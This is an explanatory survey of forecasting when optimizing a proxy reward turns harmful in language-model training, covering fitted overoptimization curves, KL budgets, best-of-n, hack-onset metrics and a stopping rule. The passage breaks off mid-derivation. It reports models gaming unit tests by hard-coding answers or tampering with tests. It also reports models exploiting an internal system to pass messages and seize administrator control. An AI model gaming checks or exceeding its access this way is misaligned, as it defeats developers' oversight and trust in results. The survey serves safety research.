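# Predicting when optimizing a proxy starts to harm the true objective

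## What does it mean to predict the point where a proxy turns harmful?

Developers train many AI systems to maximize a score that a computer can calculate. A computer can seldom calculate how well a system does what the developers really want, such as writing a correct program or giving an honest answer, so they use a measurable substitute called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that the same behavior would earn under the intended objective. The two usually rise together early in training. Later, further optimization can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which researchers call overoptimization. The turning point is the amount of optimization at which the true reward peaks and begins to fall. Predicting it means saying where it lies before training gets there.

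Ambulance services faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Governments in the UK set a target for crews to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. Response time is a reasonable proxy for good care because a crew that arrives sooner can do more. But a service could also improve the figure without treating anyone better, for instance by changing which calls it classed as urgent. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the UK countries and examined evidence of gaming in England. Only England built the target into published ratings that put chief executives' jobs at risk, and only England met it. The pressure that got services to meet the target also gave them a reason to game it. How much they game a target can vary over time and between organizations, and Tenbensel,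 Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied why this happened with a six-hour limit on emergency-department stays.

In programming, the usual proxy is a set of unit tests, which automatically run pieces of code and compare the results with the expected ones. A model can pass them by writing a program that works, but also by hard-coding the expected answers or interfering with the tests. An exploit is a behavior, like these last two, that the proxy rewards but the true objective does not. Reward hacking is earning high proxy reward while failing the intended objective. Current models do this outside toy problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having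 retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," leaves out the timing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* why a proxy doesn't fail immediately. It does harm only where it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, and at the start of training it mostly ranks them correctly. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and for those outputs, surface features such as length can dominate the score.

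### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write. Seen as a distribution over possible outputs, the model is the policy, and before any reinforcement learning it is the initial policy. In each training step the policy writes several answers to each of a handful of prompts. Every such attempt is a rollout, and an evaluator gives each rollout its proxy reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, then compares a rollout only with the others for the same prompt. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, gives the formula as

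$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt, and $A_i$ is the rollout's "advantage". The update adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

If one of 16 rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 1. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a problem that *RePO* associates with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners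 often run GRPO with far more rollouts per prompt than older methods because each advantage depends on the other rollouts' rewards. The calculation treats honest successes and exploits the same way, so if the only success was a hack, the update reinforces it.

A run repeats this step hundreds of times or more, and developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, which they can test later. Each step is partly random because the policy samples its answers using a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. Two runs with the same training recipe (the initial policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as learning rate and rollouts per prompt) but different seeds will produce different rollouts and therefore different updates, and small early differences can grow.

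### How far the model has moved

The number of steps is a crude measure of optimization, since a step at a high learning rate moves the model further than a step at a low one. Researchers therefore often use the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become since training began. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training removes outputs that made up half of the original probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is about 0.69 nats. A KL budget is a limit on this divergence, set so that optimization stops before the turning point.

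Best-of-*n* optimizes a proxy without any training, by sampling *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Many studies have calculated its KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. For long texts, each of which is very improbable, the formula is close to the true divergence as long as *n* is not too large.

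In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* before reaching its turning point, so a KL budget worked out for one method does not apply to the other.

### Two shapes of failure

Gao and colleagues also produced the standard example of a gradual failure. They optimized against proxy reward models of many sizes and scored the results with a larger model in place of human judges. As KL divergence grew, the true reward rose, flattened and then declined, smoothly enough for them to fit simple curves to it. The flattening gives a forecaster some evidence of the decline before it begins.

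The other shape is a long flat period followed by a rapid rise. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model earned a hidden bonus for using a word unrelated to its writing task. The share of outputs containing the word stayed near zero, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps and stayed high. The flat period provides very little data to extrapolate from. One of the words appeared in 0.16% of outputs before training. At that rate, about four in five batches of 128 outputs, the size Prime Intellect used, would not contain the word at all.

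KL divergence doesn't help much with this second shape. Gao and colleagues warned that small, well-aimed changes to a policy could alter its behavior substantially with little increase in KL divergence. For example, if a policy goes from using an exploit in 0.16% of its outputs to using it in half of them, and nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 2.5 nats. That is less than half of what the formula gives for best-of-1,000.

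Both kinds of change can occur in one run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with known gaps. The pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, which were not used in training, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. Outright hacking, by the paper's definition, became frequent only around step 164. Between those steps, a growing share of programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Correct forecasts of the turning point and of the start of frequent hacking would therefore have differed by about sixty steps.

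### When does hacking begin?

The hack rate is the share of sampled outputs that use an exploit, and the onset of hacking is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. Researchers have not settled on one threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which forecasts onsets by simulation, uses a threshold of half of all rollouts. Beigi and colleagues use a quarter, and require the rate to stay above it for two consecutive evaluations so that a single unusual sample does not count as an onset.

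The choice of rule changes when the onset falls and, for some models, whether there is one at all. The quarter rule puts the onset in the 14-billion-parameter run at about step 164. The half rule puts it later than about step 180, when the hack rate was still only around 0.40. Beigi and colleagues also trained base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, which finished with hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50. These models clearly had an onset by the quarter rule, but at most barely reached one by the half rule.

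The two groups also define hacks differently. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the complete tests. In one of their two environments, Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if it tampers with the tests in a harmful way, even if its program is correct. A hack rate of 0.25 therefore means something different in each study, regardless of the threshold each one uses.

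### What a forecast may look at

Forecasts differ in the information they use, and that largely settles what anyone can do with the answer.

| Information | Typical forecast | What developers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | A stopping rule or KL budget that follows from assumptions about the proxy's errors | The whole plan, if the assumptions hold |
| The initial policy | Many samples from the model before training, with a count of the exploits among them | Prompts, evaluator and settings |
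| Other runs | A curve or simulator fitted to cheaper or earlier runs | Prompts, evaluator and settings |
| The run in progress | Measurements at successive checkpoints that may move before the hack rate does | Whether to stop, intervene or return to an earlier checkpoint |

A single method can draw on more than one row. Deng and colleagues use samples from the initial policy and complete records of other runs, but no data from the run they want to predict. They did not rely on the initial policy alone because, in their experiments, a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the half mark. A measurement from the run in progress reflects chance events in that run, which samples taken beforehand cannot, but it is of little use if it comes only a few steps before the takeover.

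### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

The obvious way to score a forecast made before training is by the error in the predicted step. Since repeated runs of one recipe reach the onset at different times, Deng and colleagues compare medians. If the median onset is step 100 in the real runs and step 120 in the forecast, the relative error is 20%. They also score the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached the onset. For this score, they penalize a forecast that is too late four times as much as one that is too early by the same margin, which makes sense because a late forecast lets training continue into hacking.

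Repeated runs provide a baseline for these errors. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the error averaged 23.5% over eight recipes. Even repeating the experiment does not predict onset to within a few steps, so a forecast should not be expected to do so. Their scoring also has a weakness, because a run that never reaches the threshold is given its final step as its onset and so scores the same as a run that reaches the threshold at the very end.

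Developers who only want to choose between recipes need a forecast that puts them in the right order of onset. They can score it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is correct and near 0 if it is no better than chance. A forecast that is always 50 steps late can still rank every recipe correctly.

Warnings issued during training need different scores. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the hack rate rises or the true reward falls, and its lead time is the number of steps between the warning and the onset. Beigi and colleagues report a lead time of about 40 steps for their indicator, which crossed its own threshold near step 124. Lead time means little by itself, because an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead time and never miss an onset. It would also give a false alarm in every run where no onset follows,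 so false alarms need to be reported alongside lead time and missed onsets, which are runs where hacking begins without a warning.

How reliable an alarm is also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose that 10 of 200 runs will turn to hacking, and that an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off in 10% of the harmless runs. It will go off in 28 runs, and 19 of those will be false alarms. Experiments that plant an exploit, and so mostly produce runs that end in hacking, offer few chances to observe false alarms.

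### Why the tests are artificial

All of these scores require someone to know the true reward, at least well enough to say when it fell or which rollouts were hacks. In ordinary training, nobody knows it that well, or measuring it thousands of times would be too expensive. Developers who could measure the true objective cheaply and reliably would train on it. Gao and colleagues needed so many labels to trace their curves that human judges were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, a "gold" evaluator that the policy was never optimized against. For code, a fuller set of hidden tests can serve the same purpose. Prime Intellect needed no judge because it could check directly whether an output contained the planted word. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues,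 2026) used a panel of three strong models from different families to avoid depending on any one judge's blind spots.

Each of these substitutes provides a known answer but is less realistic. A gold model makes errors of its own. Researchers can only plant exploits they have thought of, and Beigi and colleagues concede that their controlled set may not capture the diversity of real reward hacking. Real cases can go unnoticed for a long time. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, and that the company found out only when the activity crashed a system in early July. Anyone scoring a forecast for that training would first have had to reconstruct when the hacking began.

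## Can the turning point be calculated from a fitted reward curve?

Anyone who can measure the true reward at several KL divergences can fit a smooth curve to the measurements and find its maximum with calculus. The curves Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 are still the usual starting point.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the curves

The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold model scored pairs of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

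They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once by best-of-*n* and once by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. They shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which means that the true reward $R$ in their formulas is the gain over the initial policy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

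The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast those gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The best evidence for the best-of-*n* curve is that it extrapolated well to data collected after Gao and colleagues chose its form. They chose it when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then sampled up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning curve from low to high divergence, but don't claim that as an advance prediction. The slope of that curve is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold near the start of training. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite there, but the modified curve extrapolated much worse.

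Both curves describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes with a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the correct answer's, so the gold model is also imperfect at scoring riddles.

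### From a curve to a KL budget

The slope of the curve is zero at its peak. For best-of-*n*, the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d\log d$ is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$. Squaring $d$ at each peak gives the corresponding KL budget.

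| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak, $d$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| KL budget, $d^2$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)$ | $\exp(2\alpha/\beta - 2)$ |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the budget | about 7.4 times the budget |

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score under best-of-*n*, but it is the budget at which the score peaks.) Both budgets depend only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so doubling both coefficients would double the gain without moving the turning point.

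For best-of-*n*, a developer can find the number of samples *n* by solving $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. For large *n* the last term is almost 1, so *n* is close to $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 5, the peak lies at $d = 2.5$, the KL budget is 6.25 nats, and *n* is about 1,400. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, so the true divergence at this *n* cannot exceed the budget. If the developer also used the formula to fit the curve, its inaccuracy matters even less, because KL is then just another scale for *n*.

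Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so developers have to use the policy's outputs to estimate the divergence during training. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the peak is at $d = 7.4$, and a run that reaches $d = 2$ at step 100 would reach the peak at about step 370.

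### How much a small error matters

The reinforcement-learning budget is an exponential function of $\alpha/\beta$, so small errors in the ratio can change it substantially. If the ratio is 3.0, the budget is about 55 nats. Overestimating the ratio by 10% raises the budget to about 99 nats, and underestimating it by 10% lowers the budget to about 30. The best-of-*n* budget is proportional to the square of the ratio, so a 10% overestimate raises it by only 21%. In the example above, this would raise the budget from 6.25 to 7.56 nats, but the number of samples, *n*, would rise from about 1,400 to about 5,200.

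A wrong budget doesn't always do much damage, though, because the curve is flat near its peak. If the true ratio is 3.0 and a developer trains to 99 nats instead of 55, the formula implies a loss of only about 5% of the gain. Stopping at 30 nats would lose about 4%. The loss grows quickly with larger errors. A developer who believes the ratio is 3.6 would train to about 181 nats and lose 27% of the gain, and one who believes it is 4.0 would train to about 403 nats and lose all of it.

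These figures assume that the true reward continues to follow the smooth curve beyond the peak. A developer making a forecast has no data past that point, and the formula does not describe exploits that take over suddenly. It is safer to treat the calculated peak as a limit to stay well below than as a target.

### Why data from before the peak say little about β

Dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by $d$ gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta\log d$, so plotting $R/d$ against $\log d$ gives a straight line with slope $-\beta$. Estimating that slope accurately requires measurements over a wide range of $\log d$, but early training covers only a narrow one. Between 1 and 9 nats of KL divergence, $\log d$ rises from 0 to 1.1. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the peak is at $\log d = 2$, so a forecaster must extend the line from 1.1 to 2, nearly doubling the range the data cover.

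Over such a short range, a slightly lower $\alpha$ can compensate for a slightly lower $\beta$. For example, a curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.333$ and another with $\alpha = 0.973$ and $\beta = 0.295$ never differ by more than 3% between 1 and 9 nats. But their ratios $\alpha/\beta$ are 3.0 and 3.3, so their turning points are at 55 and 99 nats. To distinguish the curves using early data, a developer would need to measure the true reward to within about 1% or 2% at several checkpoints.

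Measurements that accurate require many comparisons. If judges compare a model's answers with reference answers on 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The first checkpoints don't help much because the formula is least reliable near the origin. More measurements later in training would narrow the range, but by then the run is closer to the turning point the developer wanted to predict.

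One workaround is to estimate the coefficients from other runs. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, the coefficients change smoothly enough with the proxy's size to allow this.

### What changes the coefficients

For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy and vary only $\beta$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. If $\alpha/\beta$ starts at 3 and $\alpha$ stays fixed, reducing $\beta$ by 10% roughly doubles the KL divergence at the peak.

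Their explanation of the two coefficients starts with the simplest kind of proxy error, where the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. This slows the improvement in true reward but never reverses it. A decline requires another cause, such as noise that is occasionally very large or outputs unlike the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar outputs, which they link to $\beta$.

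More training data for the proxy also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues had expected any two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons to be equally robust, whatever their combination of size and data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could estimate the turning point from the proxy's held-out error, which is easy to measure.

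Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The gap between proxy reward and true reward was also nearly the same. If this held generally, developers could measure a KL budget on a small policy and apply it to a large one. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and say they may have missed a trend.

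### Why a KL penalty did not help

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, but the true reward at a given divergence was about the same for every penalty strength, including zero.

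The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in true reward, so it did not improve the frontier, which is the best true reward available at each divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, anyone using a penalty still needs a forecast to choose its strength, which determines where the policy stops.

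Retraining the proxy partway through is more promising, at least in theory. Suppose a developer divides training into $k$ equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances $d$ add up. The true reward is then $d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$, which peaks at $k$ times the original $d$. Because the KL divergence is $d^2$, two rounds would quadruple the KL budget and three would multiply it by nine.

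Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also use a gold reward model, suggest that this limit comes early. Overoptimization weakened with each round, but the improvements began to level off after the third.

### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment algorithms, such as the well-known Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). These algorithms adjust the policy directly so that it favors the preferred answer in each comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, even though the policy might be expected to have less opportunity to find a proxy's mistakes, since it never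 samples new answers for a proxy to score.

Rafailov et al. (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons. They tested three algorithms, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. As a substitute for the true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, over 256 test prompts. With loose constraints, models often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew.

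Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about as well. Two formulas can fit the measurements equally well and still put the peak in different places. The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is much more sensitive to errors because its location grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$. A good fit after the fact is also weaker evidence than the advance test that the best-of-*n* curve passed in 2022.

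The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and, under IPO, showed little or none. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result beside Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size has little effect. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy's own probabilities define the reward that training fits. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the peak.

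Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training statistics could substitute for the true reward. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately a model ranked the comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to fit the curve therefore still needs independent judgments at several checkpoints.

### How much divergence can a dataset support?

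Gao and colleagues' results lacked a clear trend for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tried to supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asking how large a KL budget a developer should allow when the proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons.

Their argument treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Choosing the best of $N$ such draws gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ and uses about $\log N$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the policy has no information about any others. If only a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing the best of about $2pM$. Together, the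 two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, beyond which more divergence cannot add to the gain. Ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats. They also construct a dataset and a policy that nearly reach the limit, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, so ten times as much data adds only about 1.15 nats. The theory therefore determines how fast the budget should grow only to within a factor of two. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula cannot give an absolute budget.

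The bound also has no turning point, because it rises with $K$ and then stays flat. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder does no harm on average. Real reward models are not best possible estimates, so the formula is better at showing when more optimization becomes pointless than when it becomes harmful.

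The gold model in these experiments was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, much stronger than the one from 2022. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues increased *n* up to 8,192 on 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average true reward. These peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$.

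Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better in the tests. Either way, data have steeply diminishing returns. The true rewards were not normally distributed in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the pattern doesn't seem to require that assumption to hold exactly.

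The paper fits the height of the peak but not its position, which is the main gap for someone who wants to predict the turning point. The advice to let the budget grow like $\log(pM)$ comes from the theory, and the fits do not test it directly. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a way of reweighting samples from the original model that approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. The paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work.

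### Verifiable rewards and current models

No published work appears to have tested Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve on a current frontier model or on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer. The lack of a test on verifiable rewards is serious because much of the training for mathematics and programming now relies on them. A learned reward model usually becomes less reliable gradually as outputs become less familiar, while a set of tests may be exactly right except for one gap, so there is no particular reason to expect the same curve in both cases.

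The closest work uses best-of-*n* on problems with checkable answers, where a learned reward model selects the answer and the check supplies the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as *n* increases. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives roughly where such a reversal should happen. It assumes that the reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones.

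Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Among *n* draws the highest is at about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the mean matters most when *n* is small and the spread matters most when *n* is large. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves and then deteriorates. Setting the two maxima equal gives

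$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

$n^\star$ marks roughly where the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's, not the exact peak, and it is as sensitive to small changes in the fitted values as the reinforcement-learning budget is. If the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.40 and about 47 when they differ by 0.36. Yano and colleagues estimate the two distributions without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to all the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. That assumption fails if the reward model prefers wrong answers on average, which is when a warning would be most useful.

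A developer who can check some answers does not need to assume any distribution. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, a method that uses a batch of outputs with both proxy and true scores to calculate the *n* that maximizes the true reward. It relies on their theorem that the true reward under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as *n* increases. The true reward usually rises and then falls, but it could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

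Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which seems too general. It holds if the true reward has a single peak when plotted against the proxy reward. But suppose outputs are good when their proxy reward lies between the 10th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and useless otherwise. Best-of-*n* then selects a good output 41% of the time at *n* = 1, 8% at *n* = 5, 68% at *n* = 200 and less than 1% at *n* = 5,000. A developer who saw the first fall would stop increasing *n* far too early, and one who saw the recovery might conclude that further increases were safe.

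Irregular curves also occur in experiments. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robot-control models in which an imperfect verifier chooses among *n* candidate actions. On one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, performance dropped sharply between *n* = 30 and *n* = 50 and partly recovered by *n* = 75. On a task that involved placing a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while the true reward of the selected actions fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it, and the robot almost never completed the task at any *n*. These cases were picked because they showed the problem clearly. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, although a perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%.

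Evidence from actual reinforcement learning with a faulty checker is more limited. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments in which a small neural network learns a one-step choice task. The share of choices the checker accepted and the share that were hacks both rose throughout training, while the share that were correct eventually fell. Beigi and colleagues' coding model showed a similar rise and fall in performance on its complete tests, at a far larger scale. Both results show that a turning point can exist under verifiable rewards, but neither provides a formula for predicting where it occurs.

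## Is there a safe point to stop when the true objective cannot be measured?

Fitting a reward curve requires measurements of the true reward at several checkpoints, which are often unavailable. A developer may still have some idea of how wrong the proxy could be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit on the proxy's error to set a rule that stops training at or before the point where the true reward starts to fall. The guarantee holds for any true reward, as long as the limit is correct.

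### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues study agents that move between a finite number of states and choose from a finite number of actions in each. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. A policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its frequencies, and a reward function is a direction. Moving the point in that direction raises the expected reward fastest, and moving it at right angles to that direction leaves it unchanged.

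The points that policies can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon, so the argument can be drawn on paper.

Suppose the proxy reward is an arrow pointing straight up and the true reward is an arrow 30 degrees away from it. Training starts inside the polygon and moves the policy straight up, which raises both rewards because the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. The policy then reaches an edge, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. It has to turn and follow the edge in the direction that still raises the proxy reward. At the next corner, it turns further from the vertical.

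Suppose the edges lead up and to the left, the first at 50 degrees from the vertical and the second at 70 degrees. Per unit of distance, each reward gains the cosine of the angle between the path and that reward's arrow.

| Part of the path | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain | True gain if the true arrow leans left | True gain if it leans right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
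| First edge | 50° | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Second edge | 70° | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

If the true arrow leans right, the true reward peaks at the corner between the two edges. If it leans left, the true reward has no turning point on this path. The proxy reward rises along the whole path in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Deriving the stopping rule

Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between a training step and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the step, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ from the step. The step is sure to increase the true reward only if $\varphi+\theta$ is below 90 degrees.

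A developer can calculate $\varphi$ without knowing the true reward, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\varphi$. At the limit, $\varphi = 90° - \theta$, and the cosine of that angle is $\sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R\rVert$$

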